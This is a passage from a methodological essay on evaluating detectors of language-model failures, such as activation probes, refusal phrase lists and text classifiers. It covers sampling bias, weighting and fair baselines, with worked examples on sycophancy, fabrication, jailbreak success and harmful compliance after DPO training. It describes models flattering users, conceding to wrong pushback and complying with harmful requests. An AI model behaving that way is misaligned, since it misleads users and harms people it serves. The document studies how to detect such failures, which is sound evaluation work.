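A probe can also influence a test before anyone labels a response. Suppose a team reads the responses that the probe scores highest, writes down the failure modes it sees, and asks reviewers to look for them in a fresh random sample. The sample is fair and the labels may all be correct, but the list omits any failure mode that the probe scores low.

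Suppose 75 of the 100 failures are flattery and 25 are fabrication. The flattery cases have 58 high, 15 middle and 2 low scores, and the fabrications have 2 high, 15 middle and 8 low. Against the 900 harmless responses, the probe has an AUC of 0.89 for flattery and 0.62 for fabrication. A team that looked for failure modes only among the high-scoring responses would probably list flattery and miss fabrication, since only 2 of the 60 high-scoring failures are fabrications. It would then report an AUC of 0.89 and believe it had covered the ways its model fails.

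More labels from the same reviewers wouldn't help, because nobody has asked them to look for fabrication. The team needs people to read a random sample without seeing the scores and describe whatever is wrong. It could also add the failure modes found in responses the phrase list flags, although both detectors would miss a fabrication with no telltale wording.

### Labelling a sample of the rest

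When the failure modes are settled and the problem is missing labels, there is a standard repair. The team labels all 150 high scorers and a random 10% of the other 850 responses, and then counts each labelled response in proportion to how many it represents. High scorers get a weight of 1 and audited responses get a weight of 10. On average, the audit gives these counts:

| | High | Middle | Low |
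|---|---|---|---|
| Failures labelled | 60 | 3 | 1 |
| Failures after weighting | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Other responses labelled | 90 | 27 | 54 |
| Other responses after weighting | 90 | 270 | 540 |

The weighted rows match the full set of 1,000, so the AUC is 0.825 again. If the team pooled its 235 labels without weights, the same average counts would give the probe an AUC of 0.712 and the phrase 0.70, and the probe's lead would seem to have almost disappeared.

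This is inverse-probability weighting. Huang (2016), in *Evaluating and comparing biomarkers*, works it out for AUC in medical studies that measure an expensive marker in only some patients. If response $i$ had a chance $\pi_i$ of being labelled and has score $s_i$, the weighted AUC with half credit for ties is

$$\widehat{\text{AUC}}_w=\frac{\displaystyle\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{1}{\pi_i\pi_j}\left[\mathbf 1(s_i>s_j)+\tfrac12\mathbf 1(s_i=s_j)\right]}{\displaystyle\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{1}{\pi_i\pi_j}},$$

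where $i$ runs over the labelled failures and $j$ over the labelled other responses. A pair of two audited responses counts 100 times, since each member stands for ten. To compare two detectors, the team computes this for each on the same labelled cases and subtracts. Huang also derives a standard error for the difference, which the usual tests for comparing AUCs get wrong when the sampling is uneven.

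The estimate is very noisy because the audit contains only about four failures, which stand for all 40 that the probe missed. Low-scoring failures affect the estimate most because the probe does worst on them, and the audit is expected to contain just one. With everything else as expected, the estimated AUC is 0.883 if the audit contains none and 0.777 if it contains two, so the label on one response can move the estimate by about 0.05.

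Under the usual large-sample approximation, the standard error is about 0.05 for the probe's AUC and about 0.07 for its lead over the phrase, so a true lead of 0.125 could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Auditing 30% of the unflagged responses instead of 10% would cut the standard error of the lead to about 0.04.

Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in simulations of 5,000 patients with a true AUC of 0.750. When they verified 10% of patients, mostly those with high test results, the corrected AUC averaged 0.758. But the middle 95% of estimates ran from 0.577 to 0.860, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. In one published cervical-cancer study they examined, a single missed case would have lowered the corrected sensitivity from 100% to 70%.

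Labelling more cases doesn't help much if very few of them have low scores. In another of their simulations, Cronin and Vickers verified 60% of patients but almost none with low results, and the corrected AUC ranged from 0.552 to 0.819. When they verified only 10% but spread those patients fairly evenly over the results, the range narrowed to 0.677 to 0.820. A team with a fixed budget should therefore be cautious about spending most of it on high scorers.

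### What the weights assume

Weighting works only if every response had a nonzero chance of being labelled and the team knows that chance. Suppose the team audits responses with middling scores but none with low scores. Weighting can't account for the ten low-scoring failures, because none of them is in the sample. If the team leaves all low-scoring responses out of the calculation, the probe's AUC is 0.708 on average. If it assumes they are all harmless, the AUC is about 0.885. The true value lies between the two, but the team can't tell where from its data.

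Among responses with the same probe score, real failures must also be as likely to be labelled as non-failures. Statisticians call this condition missing at random. Zhu and Ghosal (2018), in *Bayesian ROC surface estimation under verification bias*, consider a design that meets it, in which every patient above a cut-off gets the definitive test and those below it have a fixed chance of getting it. The team's audit has the same design, with responses in place of patients and labelling in place of the test.

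User complaints can easily break the condition. Suppose complaints make unflagged failures twice as likely as other unflagged responses to be reviewed, but the team still gives every audited response a weight of 10. The missed failures then count double, and the probe's AUC comes out at about 0.77. Arifin and Yusof explain that when labelling depends on the true label in some unknown way, one of the available corrections can give only a range of possible values.

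It is much safer to draw the audit sample with a random number generator and record the selection probabilities beforehand. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach for algorithms that search electronic health records (EHRs) for a disease. Reviewers check every patient the algorithm flags and a simple random sample of the rest, so the weights come from the design and don't need a model of who got reviewed. The paper also gives formulas for choosing the sample size before the review begins. Its method assumes that reviewers are always right, which is a strong assumption for something like sycophancy. Hiding the probe scores from reviewers would at least keep them from marking a response as a failure because the probe flagged it.

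### Which cases to label when comparing two detectors

Search-engine researchers have faced this problem for decades because no one can judge every document for every query. They usually use pooling, in which assessors judge all the top results from several search systems. Random sampling alone often doesn't work. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021), an account of a search evaluation on COVID-19 research, notes that relevant documents are usually so rare that a random sample small enough to judge would be expected to contain none.

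Anything outside the pool counts as irrelevant, which can penalise a new system for finding good documents that the older ones missed. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (Nelson, Bhathena et al., 2026) measured this penalty for 11 search systems on four benchmarks. For each family of systems in turn, it treated the documents that only that family had found as irrelevant. This lowered a system's score by up to 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1 on the worst-affected benchmark, and reversed 19 pairwise rankings across all four. Having a language model judge every document that a new system contributed removed all 19 reversals.

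Pooling can still allow fair evaluation of systems that didn't contribute to the pool. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) found this for new neural systems on a collection from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. The rationale is that many diverse, effective systems will together find most of the relevant documents. This reasoning doesn't apply to a set of responses selected by one probe, because that pool has only one contributor.

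For a probe and a phrase, the equivalent of a pool is every response that either detector flags. In the example with the independent phrase, the phrase adds 101 responses to the 150 high scorers, and the combined 251 include 80 of the 100 failures. The team still has to sample the other 749 responses, because AUC depends on every response. Nelson and colleagues could stop at the pool because their measures depend mostly on the top results. If the team assumed that the 749 were harmless, it would get an AUC of 0.872 for the probe and 0.764 for the phrase. The lead of 0.108 would be close to the true lead, but both AUCs would be too high.

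The table shows what each design costs and how precisely it measures the probe's lead, using the same approximation as before.

| What the team labels | Labels | Failures found | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's flags and 10% of the rest | 235 | 64 | 0.07 |
| Random sample | 235 | 24 | 0.06 |
| Both detectors' flags and 10% of the rest | 326 | 82 | 0.03 |
| Random sample | 326 | 33 | 0.05 |

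A plain random sample measures the lead slightly better than the probe-first audit for the same number of labels, even though it finds far fewer failures. It includes about nine failures that the probe missed, compared with about four in the audit, and it needs no weights. It has this advantage only when failures are fairly common. If only 1% of responses were failures, a random sample of 235 would contain two or three.

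Labelling both detectors' flags works best because the comparison depends heavily on responses that the detectors treat differently. The standard error of 0.03 is rough because only about two failures in the random part represent the 20 that both detectors missed. But even if the random part contained no failures, the estimated lead would still be about 0.11, compared with about 0.25 under the probe-first audit.

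In this design, a response that either detector flagged has a weight of 1, and the rest have a weight of 10. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* illustrates the general rule with two medical tests. For each combination of results, it divides the counts by the share of patients who had the definitive test. In one combination, 109 of the 111 patients had it, so 8 patients with disease became 8.146.

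A team can also make the chance of labelling rise smoothly with the probe score instead of jumping at a threshold. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) uses this approach to measure classifiers on rare categories, but warns that many neural networks' scores are poorly calibrated, especially for such categories. Poor scores make the sampling less efficient, but they add little bias to the estimate in large samples, provided that every response has a nonzero chance of being labelled and the team uses the right weights.

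If the team later adds a third detector, they will have to label some of the responses it flags too. *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions* (2016) warns that fixed rules for choosing which documents to judge remain biased when new systems arrive, and bases its method on random sampling instead. A random test set therefore favours no detector, including any built later, which is an advantage that the standard errors above don't reflect.

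### Judging a probe by what happens after retraining

Another way to avoid the problem is to act on each detector's ranking and measure the outcome. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, did this with the training data of OLMo 2 7B, an open model from AllenAI. Part of its training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the accepted response in a pair to the rejected one. After this stage, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests that carried a harmless formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit, but refused the same requests without the instruction.

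Xiao and Aranguri wanted to find which of the 378,341 preference pairs had caused the behaviour. They collected 150 prompts that triggered it and built a difference-of-means probe from a harmful and a harmless response to each prompt. For every training pair, they subtracted the rejected response's activations from the accepted response's, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the probe's direction. They removed the top-ranked pairs, repeated the DPO training and measured how often the new model complied.

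They compared this ranking with random removal and two other rankings. One used an LLM judge to score how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one. The other, LESS, identifies training pairs that would change the model's weights in the same direction as examples of the harmful behaviour. With no pairs removed, the model gave harmful responses 7.63% of the time.

| Pairs removed | Probe | LLM judge | LESS | Random |
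|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5.13% | 3.48% | 3.75% | 6.78% |
| 12,000 | 3.30% | 3.90% | 3.10% | 8.18% |
| 30,000 | 2.86% | 3.61% | 5.78% | 6.67% |

Removing the probe's top 30,000 pairs cut harmful responses by 63%, the best result in the table. But both other methods did better when the team removed only 3,000 pairs, and LESS did slightly better at 12,000, so the best method depends on how much data a developer is willing to lose. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on the probe's top 30,000 pairs, instead of removing them, cut harmful responses by 78%, though the probe did much worse than both other methods at 12,000 pairs.

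This test avoids the bias in the 1,000-response example because the probe did not choose the test cases. Xiao and Aranguri measured compliance on 120 prompts from real users, which they found with a text pattern and an LLM judge, although they also used these prompts to choose the probe's layer. The test also required no one to label any of the 378,341 pairs. The drawback is that every entry in the table needed a new training run. The published confidence intervals come from resampling prompts, so they leave out variation between training runs. Random removal gave rates from 6.67% to 8.18%, which suggests that differences of half a point between methods mean little.

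Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a post on the same study from the company where Aranguri works, reports that the probe ranks the data at a tenth of the rivals' cost "once trained". Ranking cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge. These figures leave out the work of finding the 150 prompts. To find them, the researchers generated 100 responses to each of 8,000 candidate prompts from each of two versions of the model, both with and without a formatting instruction, and had GPT-5-mini score all 3.2 million responses. That is over four times as many as the judge scored when it ranked the whole dataset.

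Xiao and Aranguri did not test a lexical ranking. They chose this behaviour partly because it has "no simple lexical signal", unlike other changes they had noticed, such as more bold text and longer replies. They report that in the top-ranked pairs, the accepted response consistently complied with a harmful request and the rejected response refused. But refusals tend to use stock wording, and the examples in Goodfire's post open with "Sorry" or "I'm sorry", so the pairs they were looking for may have a simple lexical signal.

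A short list of refusal phrases could therefore pick out pairs in which only the rejected response refuses, using almost no compute. It would also pick out pairs in which the accepted response rightly answers a harmless question, so it might remove useful data. It might also miss refusals in unusual words. Most pairs would tie at zero, but ties matter less when choosing pairs to remove than when ordering the whole dataset. One more training run at each removal size would show how much of the 63% reduction a phrase list could achieve.

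## How hand-written phrase lists and formatting counts perform

A hand-written phrase list is most likely to work for detecting refusals, because chat models often refuse in stock wording such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Researchers use such lists to study needless refusals and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply with a request it should refuse.

### Refusal lists

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, sent 2,622 prompts, most of them jailbreak attempts, to 82 models and collected about 215,000 responses. They counted a response as a successful jailbreak if it contained none of the 30 refusal phrases on their list, was at least ten characters long and was not an error message or a block from the model's provider. They also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each of 38,947 responses gave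 substantive help with the request.

The phrase list and the judge give similar rankings of which models are easiest to jailbreak. Across 79 models, the two sets of success rates have a Spearman rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean an identical order. But the list gives a much higher average success rate, 51.3% compared with 22.6% for the judge. The average absolute gap for a single model is 28.8 points, almost the same as the 28.7-point gap between the averages, so the list must give the higher rate for nearly every model.

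That order ranks models, but a team sorting responses needs the list to classify each response correctly. The list flagged 48.7% of responses as refusals, while the judge marked 77.4% as giving no substantive help. Even if the judge marked all of those refusals as unhelpful, the list would have caught only 63% of the responses that the judge marked as unhelpful. Part of this gap arises because refusing and being unhelpful are different things. A response that agrees to help and then offers nothing useful is not a refusal, but the judge would still mark it as unhelpful.

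The gap between the phrase list and the judge can also change when an intervention changes how models write. Helm and colleagues tested a defence that places an example of a refused attack before each prompt. On 100 harmless prompts, the defence cut compliance from 73% to 41% according to the list, but only from 68% to 47% according to the judge. They had used the list to pick each model's defence from 220 candidates, so a candidate that made models use more stock refusal phrases would have scored well even if the models still helped. Borrowing a defence from the most similar model reduced attacks more than borrowing one from the same provider, by 4.1 points according to the list and 0.9 points according to the judge.

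Human labels give a clearer view of single responses. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, a study of requests to design toxins, checked 31 refusal phrases from the HarmBench benchmark against human labels on 200 responses. Their published rates correspond to these counts:

| | List finds a phrase | List finds nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 53 | 41 | 94 |
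| Other responses | 4 | 102 | 106 |

Of the responses the phrase list flags, 93% are refusals, but the list misses 44% of all refusals, mostly indirectly worded ones. The AUC formula for a binary feature gives the list about 0.76, far better than the 0.55 for a phrase found in 12% of failures. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the list catching a larger share of its target cases.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports closer agreement on XSTest, a set of unsafe requests mixed with harmless ones that look unsafe. Phrase matching agreed with human labels on 90.0% of responses, and WildGuard, a fine-tuned classifier, agreed on 96.3%. These figures cover only responses on which the human annotators agreed with one another, which are probably also easier for a phrase list to classify.

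A phrase list's performance also depends on whether the model being tested has learned the stock refusal phrases. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends phrase matching on XSTest by citing earlier work that found it close to human judgement. For fine-tuned models, its list usually found more needless refusals than the guard model LlamaGuard-3. For a base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions, the list found a needless refusal rate of 0.4%, while the guard model found 3.2%. The paper explains that base models do not reliably refuse in standard phrases. Using the list to measure how this training affects refusals therefore risks counting a change in wording as a change in behaviour.

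### What refusal lists get wrong

Phrase lists sometimes flag an answer that complies because it contains a refusal phrase. For *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of bias evaluation, a reviewer read 67 responses that a refusal filter had flagged and confirmed 63 as refusals. All 54 responses that began with the phrase were refusals. Of the 13 with the phrase further in, nine were refusals and four were substantive answers, 495 to 1,353 characters long, to prompts about North Korea.

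The filter's precision was 94%, but two of its four false positives were the only flagged responses from Gemma 3 and Mistral. Every confirmed refusal came from Llama 3.1. Ranking the models by flags would have wrongly credited the other two with one refusal each. The audit can't show how many refusals the filter missed, because the reviewer read only flagged responses.

Matching only at the start of a response would have removed all four mistakes but would have missed nine of the 63 refusals. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) uses this rule after converting responses to lower case and stripping leading spaces. Its list includes "no,", which would also match an ordinary negative answer to a yes-or-no question, so the same list could fail badly on another task. A list that contains "can't" with a straight apostrophe will miss the same word with a curly one.

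A phrase list written for a narrow task can have very few false positives. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) studied questions that have no answer, and its list included "undefined" and "no solution" as well as "cannot". An LLM-assisted review of 4,500 outputs found four false positives. The paper still replaced the list with an LLM-assisted rubric for its main results.

Missed refusals are harder to fix. A phrase list misses "That's a topic I'd rather leave alone" because the sentence contains no typical refusal phrase, and an English list misses refusals written in French. If 30% of refusals in a test set were in other languages, an English list could catch at most 70% of them and its AUC could not exceed 0.85. Adding translations would help with other languages, but nobody can list every indirect way to decline.

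The absence of a refusal phrase is also poor evidence that a model complied. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) suppressed features linked to refusal in two models. Under a strong intervention, one response to a harmful request was the word "the" repeated. Another answered a request about an illegal brothel with ordinary advice on starting a home business. A phrase list counts both as successful jailbreaks. Llama Guard also misclassified them, but a classifier from HarmBench did not. An experiment that scores an intervention by the absence of refusal phrases can therefore report success because the intervention broke the model.

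Some disagreements between a phrase list and an LLM judge come from how refusal is defined. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes a refusal judge that wrongly flagged partial refusals and refusals followed by general information. The paper reports rewriting the judge's instructions so that such responses did not count as refusals. A phrase list would also flag many of them, which would be useful to a team studying partial refusals.

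### Sycophancy, in seven steps

Sycophancy has less stock wording than refusal, and counts of individual features can move in different directions. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* uses 25 prompts, each with a generated neutral answer. A model then rewrote each answer to be more sycophantic in three steps and, separately, more rejecting in three steps, which gave 175 responses at seven levels. The table shows the averages at five of these levels.

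| | −3 | −1 | Neutral | +1 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness rate | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Hedge rate | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Exclamation marks per 100 tokens | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 1.29 | 0.86 |
| Length in tokens | 351 | 412 | 454 | 431 | 370 |
| Judge's score, from −10 to 10 | −9.22 | −5.78 | 6.04 | 9.70 | 9.50 |

The politeness rate triples from one end of the scale to the other, but nearly all of the increase comes before the neutral level. The rate can help separate rejecting answers from the rest, but it barely separates neutral answers from sycophantic ones, which is what a team looking for sycophancy needs. Raw counts, uncorrected for length, would do worse. If the rates are per token, a neutral answer contains about 3.6 polite terms on average and an extremely sycophantic one about 3.3.

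Hedges are more useful because they nearly disappear as soon as the answers become sycophantic. On the same assumption, a neutral answer contains nearly three hedges and an answer at +1 contains fewer than one. The team would have to sort by the fewest hedges rather than the most.

Average length peaks at the neutral level and falls on both sides. Ranking the levels by average length puts only 11 of the 21 pairs in the right order, about as many as chance would. Suppose every sycophantic answer has 400 words, half of the other answers are neutral with 450, and half are rejecting with 350. Each sycophantic answer is longer than half of the others and shorter than the rest, so the AUC of length is exactly 0.50, whichever direction the answers are sorted in. A rule that flags answers between 375 and 425 words would still classify every answer correctly.

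AUC measures only how well a feature ranks failures towards one end of the list, so it misses this pattern in length. The team can use the pattern by scoring each answer on how close its length is to 400 words, but finding that number requires labelled examples, which makes the baseline a fitted one.

The judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.887 with the intended level. The paper concludes that the rewrites changed behaviour rather than surface wording, because these scores rose steeply while style shifted only modestly. But a steep rise doesn't necessarily mean a better ranking. In the same study, the average positive score from VADER, a sentiment scorer built on a hand-written word list, rose from 0.169 to 0.363 and put 20 of the 21 pairs of levels in the right order, compared with 19 for the judge's average score.

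VADER's averages don't establish that it is the better detector, because they don't show how much the scores of individual answers overlap. The judge's correlation of 0.887 comes from individual answers, so a fair comparison would need the same type of correlation for VADER and the phrase rates.

The responses were also unusually easy to recognise. Some of the most sycophantic ones address the user as "Most Illustrious" or "Supreme Being", and a list of a few dozen such titles would probably find many of them. An LLM judge separately rated particular traits from 0 to 4. Overt flattery averaged 4.00 at all three sycophantic levels, but agreement with the user's beliefs averaged only 0.96 at the highest level, below the 1.56 for neutral answers. The data are therefore much better evidence about flattery than about giving way to a user who is wrong.

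The politeness list may not have measured politeness. The judge's politeness score peaked at 2.48 for neutral answers and fell to 0.08 for the most sycophantic ones, yet the list's rate for those sycophantic answers was tied for its highest. These answers may have contained many courteous words but been so grovelling that the judge no longer considered them polite.

The learned detector in this study has a similar weakness. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into features, and keeps the features whose average activation rises steadily with the level of sycophancy. Their combined activation had a correlation of 0.75 with judged flattery but only 0.03 with agreement with the user's beliefs. The paper presents the overall pattern as evidence that the features track sycophancy rather than surface confounds. But flattery and positive sentiment are the parts of sycophancy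 that are easiest to count with a word list. The study compared its detector only with LLM judges and other probes, so it is unclear how much of the detector's accuracy a good flattery list could match.

### Counts as a check on the data

Counts that make poor detectors can still be useful for checking a dataset before training. For example, if hedges are equally common in both classes at every length, a detector can't succeed by counting them. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, used counts this way when they trained reward models to prefer harmful medical or financial advice. They wanted to know whether the preference for harm would spread to other subjects. If the harmful answers had also been much longer, the models might have learned to prefer long answers instead.

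They also trained a control on pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer answer marked as preferred. Each dataset had 1,000 pairs.

| Training pairs | Tokens, preferred | Tokens, other | Hedges, preferred | Hedges, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical harm | 221 | 235 | 5.76 | 5.85 |
| Financial harm | 202 | 223 | 4.40 | 4.53 |
| Politeness control | 139 | 107 | 6.05 | 4.43 |

In both harmful sets, the preferred answers are slightly shorter and have slightly fewer hedges, so a preference for longer or more hedged answers would have pushed the models away from harm. Puri and Prakash achieved this balance by setting length and hedging for each batch independently of the label, and by generating the harmful and sound answers in separate passes so that the generator would not give them contrasting styles.

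The control is badly unbalanced. Its preferred answers are 29% longer and contain 37% more hedges. The preferred answer has an exclamation mark in 41% of pairs, and the other answer never has one, so checking for exclamation marks alone would identify preferred answers with an AUC of about 0.705. Most of the difference in hedges comes from length, since the preferred answers contain about 4.4 hedges per 100 tokens and the others about 4.1.

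The imbalance may have affected the results. After training, the control model preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of test pairs, up from zero. The harmful answers in those pairs had more hedges on average, and the correlation between the model's preferences and the difference in hedges rose from 0.07 to 0.26. Puri and Prakash suggest that hedging could explain some of the 9.5%. They also found that the more polite answers tended to be less specific, which neither count would detect.

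Equal averages are not quite enough for such a check. A set of 220-token answers has the same average length as an even mix of 100-token and 340-token answers, but a detector could easily tell the two sets apart. Puri and Prakash also calculated how often the preferred answer in a pair was the longer or more hedged one, which is AUC computed within pairs. This would still miss a band in the middle, like the one in the 400-word example, so it helps to plot the distributions. Balanced counts also don't rule out differences in words that nobody counted, so researchers fit text classifiers as well.

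### When a hand-written list is a fair baseline

A phrase list is a fair test of a probe only if the behaviour has stock wording. Refusals usually do, overt flattery often does, and an invented citation usually doesn't, so a team learns very little about its probe by beating a phrase list at detecting fabrication. A team can check for stock wording beforehand by reading a few dozen failures from the training data and seeing whether the same phrases keep coming up.

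The team should also finish the list before anyone looks at the test data. Choosing phrases from the test failures is unfair to the probe, because with enough candidates some will match by luck. Suppose the test set has 100 failures and 100 other responses, and the team considers 1,000 phrases that each have a 2% chance of occurring in any response, so none of them helps identify failures. On average, about 19 will still occur in at least four failures and in none of the other responses. If the phrases occur independently, a list of those 19 would catch about 58% of the test failures with no false alarms, for an AUC of 0.79. On new responses, its AUC would be 0.50.

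Researchers should not use the test cases to write the phrase list, just as they should not use them to train the probe. They can fairly write the list from the probe's training examples and revise it as often as they like on a separate validation set. A published list is even safer if it was written for similar models and requests.

A list of only two or three phrases makes the comparison unfair in the probe's favour. The 31 phrases that Quan and colleagues tested caught 56% of refusals and had an AUC of 0.76. If a team had kept only three of them, which caught 20%, the AUC could not have been above 0.60. A probe with an AUC of 0.72 would then have seemed much better than wording alone, even though the full list would have beaten it. A fair comparison therefore needs a carefully written list.

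Longer responses are more likely to contain a listed phrase by accident. If accidental matches occur about once per 1,000 words, they will appear in roughly 10% of 100-word responses and 39% of 500-word responses. They therefore inflate the list's measured performance when failures are longer than other responses and reduce it when failures are shorter. For refusals, searching only the first sentence gives every response a similar chance of an accidental match. For behaviours that can appear anywhere, the team can compare responses of similar length and report the AUC of length alone beside the list's AUC.

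## Head-to-head tests of fitted text classifiers, length and probes

A fitted text classifier is a stronger baseline than a phrase list, and several recent studies have compared one with a probe on the same behaviour. The two often differ in AUC by only a few hundredths, and an uneven set-up can easily produce a gap of that size.

### What makes a comparison even

The probe and the text classifier should work from the same text. The activation at any token depends on all the tokens before it, so a probe on the last token of a conversation can draw on the user's question even when the classifier receives only the response. In an Alignment Forum post that introduces tests for methods of analysing model reasoning, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues warn against tests that hide the beginning of a text. Later activations still carry information about the hidden part, so a probe can use information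 that is missing from the text-based detector's input.

The detectors should also learn from the same labelled examples and get a similar amount of tuning. Suppose a team fits a probe at each of 30 layers, all equally good, and chance moves each measured AUC by about 0.03. If those errors were independent, the best of the 30 would score about 0.06 too high on average. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real boost would be smaller, but a text classifier fitted once gets none. Choosing the layer on validation data avoids this bias.

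*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) has a good design for comparing text classifiers with probes. Both predict which of the 450 prompts in XSTest are unsafe. The text classifiers use the same eight folds as the probes (a fold is a slice of the data held back for testing) and the same kind of logistic regression, with word frequencies in place of activations. The paper tests single words, single words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and the number of characters alone. It uses the character sequences as the baseline because they did best. With so few prompts, many words occur only once or twice, but "kill", "killing" and "killer" share sequences that a classifier can learn from.

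Folds make it harder to calculate an interval because any two of the eight training sets share six-sevenths of their examples. The paper therefore also trains each detector once on all 450 prompts and tests it on a separate set.

The last requirement is a confidence interval on the difference between the two AUCs, calculated on the same test cases. A bootstrap can provide this if each resample is used to compute both AUCs. Pairing matters because hard cases tend to be hard for both detectors. If each AUC has a standard error of 0.03 and their correlation is 0.8, the standard error of the difference is about 0.019. Treating the AUCs as independent would give 0.042, and a real lead of 0.05 would be indistinguishable from noise.

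### A higher score and added information

Asking which detector has the higher AUC is different from asking whether the probe adds anything to the text. A combined model answers the second question. The team fits

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)}=\beta_0+\beta_1 s_{\text{text}}+\beta_2 s_{\text{probe}},$$

where $Y=1$ marks a failure and the two $s$ terms are the detectors' scores, and then checks on new cases whether this model beats the text classifier alone. The scores used for fitting must come from examples that neither detector trained on. A classifier with 10,000 word features can fit its training data almost perfectly, so its scores there would look far more reliable than they are.

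Suppose the text classifier and the probe both have an AUC of 0.76, with normally distributed scores of equal spread in each class. Combining them raises the AUC to 0.84 if their errors are independent, but leaves it at 0.76 if they make exactly the same errors. A probe that loses the head-to-head test may therefore still be worth running. Under the same assumptions, with independent errors, adding a probe with an AUC of 0.70 would raise a text classifier's AUC from 0.84 to about 0.87.

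A probe that clearly outperforms a text classifier captures some information that the classifier's score lacks, though a better text classifier might recover that information from the words.

In their study of high-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues combined probes with text-based detectors, using language models instead of word counts. They sent the cases nearest the probe's median score to a language model and averaged the two scores. For most of the models they tried, the combination beat both of its parts, even when the language model was worse than the probe. The exceptions were a strong detector, prompted Llama-3.3-70B, which the probe could not improve, and a weak one, prompted Gemma-3-1B, which made the results much worse. A plain average weights a bad detector as heavily as a good one, and fitted weights would probably have prevented this.

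### Sycophancy after pushback

Baez and colleagues built conversations in which a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant disagrees, and the user objects with one of ten stock phrases, such as "No, that's not right." The model's next reply either concedes or maintains the disagreement. As a control, they trained a TF-IDF classifier on the replies. The table compares this classifier with probes trained and tested on the same kind of sycophancy.

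| Model and kind of sycophancy | TF-IDF | Probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B-IT, factual | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT, opinion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, factual | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, opinion | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The paper gives the range for Gemma as 0.01 to 0.03, presumably from unrounded figures. Baez and colleagues conclude that Gemma's sycophantic replies are distinctive enough to detect from text alone, and that Llama's activations contain at least a little more information than the wording does.

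These gaps are uncertain because the test sets are small. Each dataset had 1,000 conversations, of which 100 were used for testing. With 50 cases in each class and a correlation of 0.5 between the two estimates, the standard error of the gap on one split would be about 0.016 for the first row and 0.036 for the last. The published figures are averages over five random splits. Averaging would cut the errors to about 0.007 and 0.016 if the splits were independent, but they all draw on the same 1,000 conversations. The gap of 0.08 is probably real, but the gap of 0.01 could easily be zero. The paper gives no confidence interval for either.

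The detectors also worked from different text. The probe used the last token of the whole conversation, so it could use information about the topic and the user's claim. If Llama gives in to users much more often on some topics than others, the probe could use that pattern but the classifier could not. Running TF-IDF on the full conversation would show how much of the 0.08 difference this explains.

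The text was also easier to classify because GPT-5-mini cut each reply down to the part that showed whether the model had given way. In the paper's examples from Gemma, the sycophantic replies open with "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" and "You're right to push back", while both non-sycophantic replies begin "Okay, I understand you disagree". A classifier can tell these apart from very few words. It would probably do worse on full replies, which have paragraphs of argument after the opening, and the probe might too.

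The study lacks a TF-IDF control where it would help most, in the test of Llama's factual probe on opinions. The probe scored only 0.61, which Baez and colleagues take as evidence that the model represents the two kinds of sycophancy differently. But a model may also use different words when it concedes a fact than when it adopts an opinion. If a TF-IDF classifier trained on factual cases also fell to about 0.6 on opinions, a change in wording could explain the drop. If it scored much higher, the paper's explanation would look stronger.

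### Toxicity, jailbreaks and sentiment

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, wanted to move probes from one language model to another without labelling data for the new model. They trained 11 linear probes on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and kept only the directions in activation space that those probes used. They then ran unlabelled texts through both models and learned a linear map between the two sets of activations. To check whether the tasks needed activations, they fitted a TF-IDF classifier with 10,000 features, which were single words and adjacent word pairs.

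| Task | TF-IDF | Probe on its own model | Moved to Qwen-2.5-3B | Moved to Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.903 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.926 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.669 |
| Sentiment | 0.834 | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.972 |
| Moderation | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.820 |

The text classifier roughly ties with the original probe on jailbreaking and comes close on moderation. It beats both moved probes on these two tasks, but it trails the original probe by 0.14 on sentiment.

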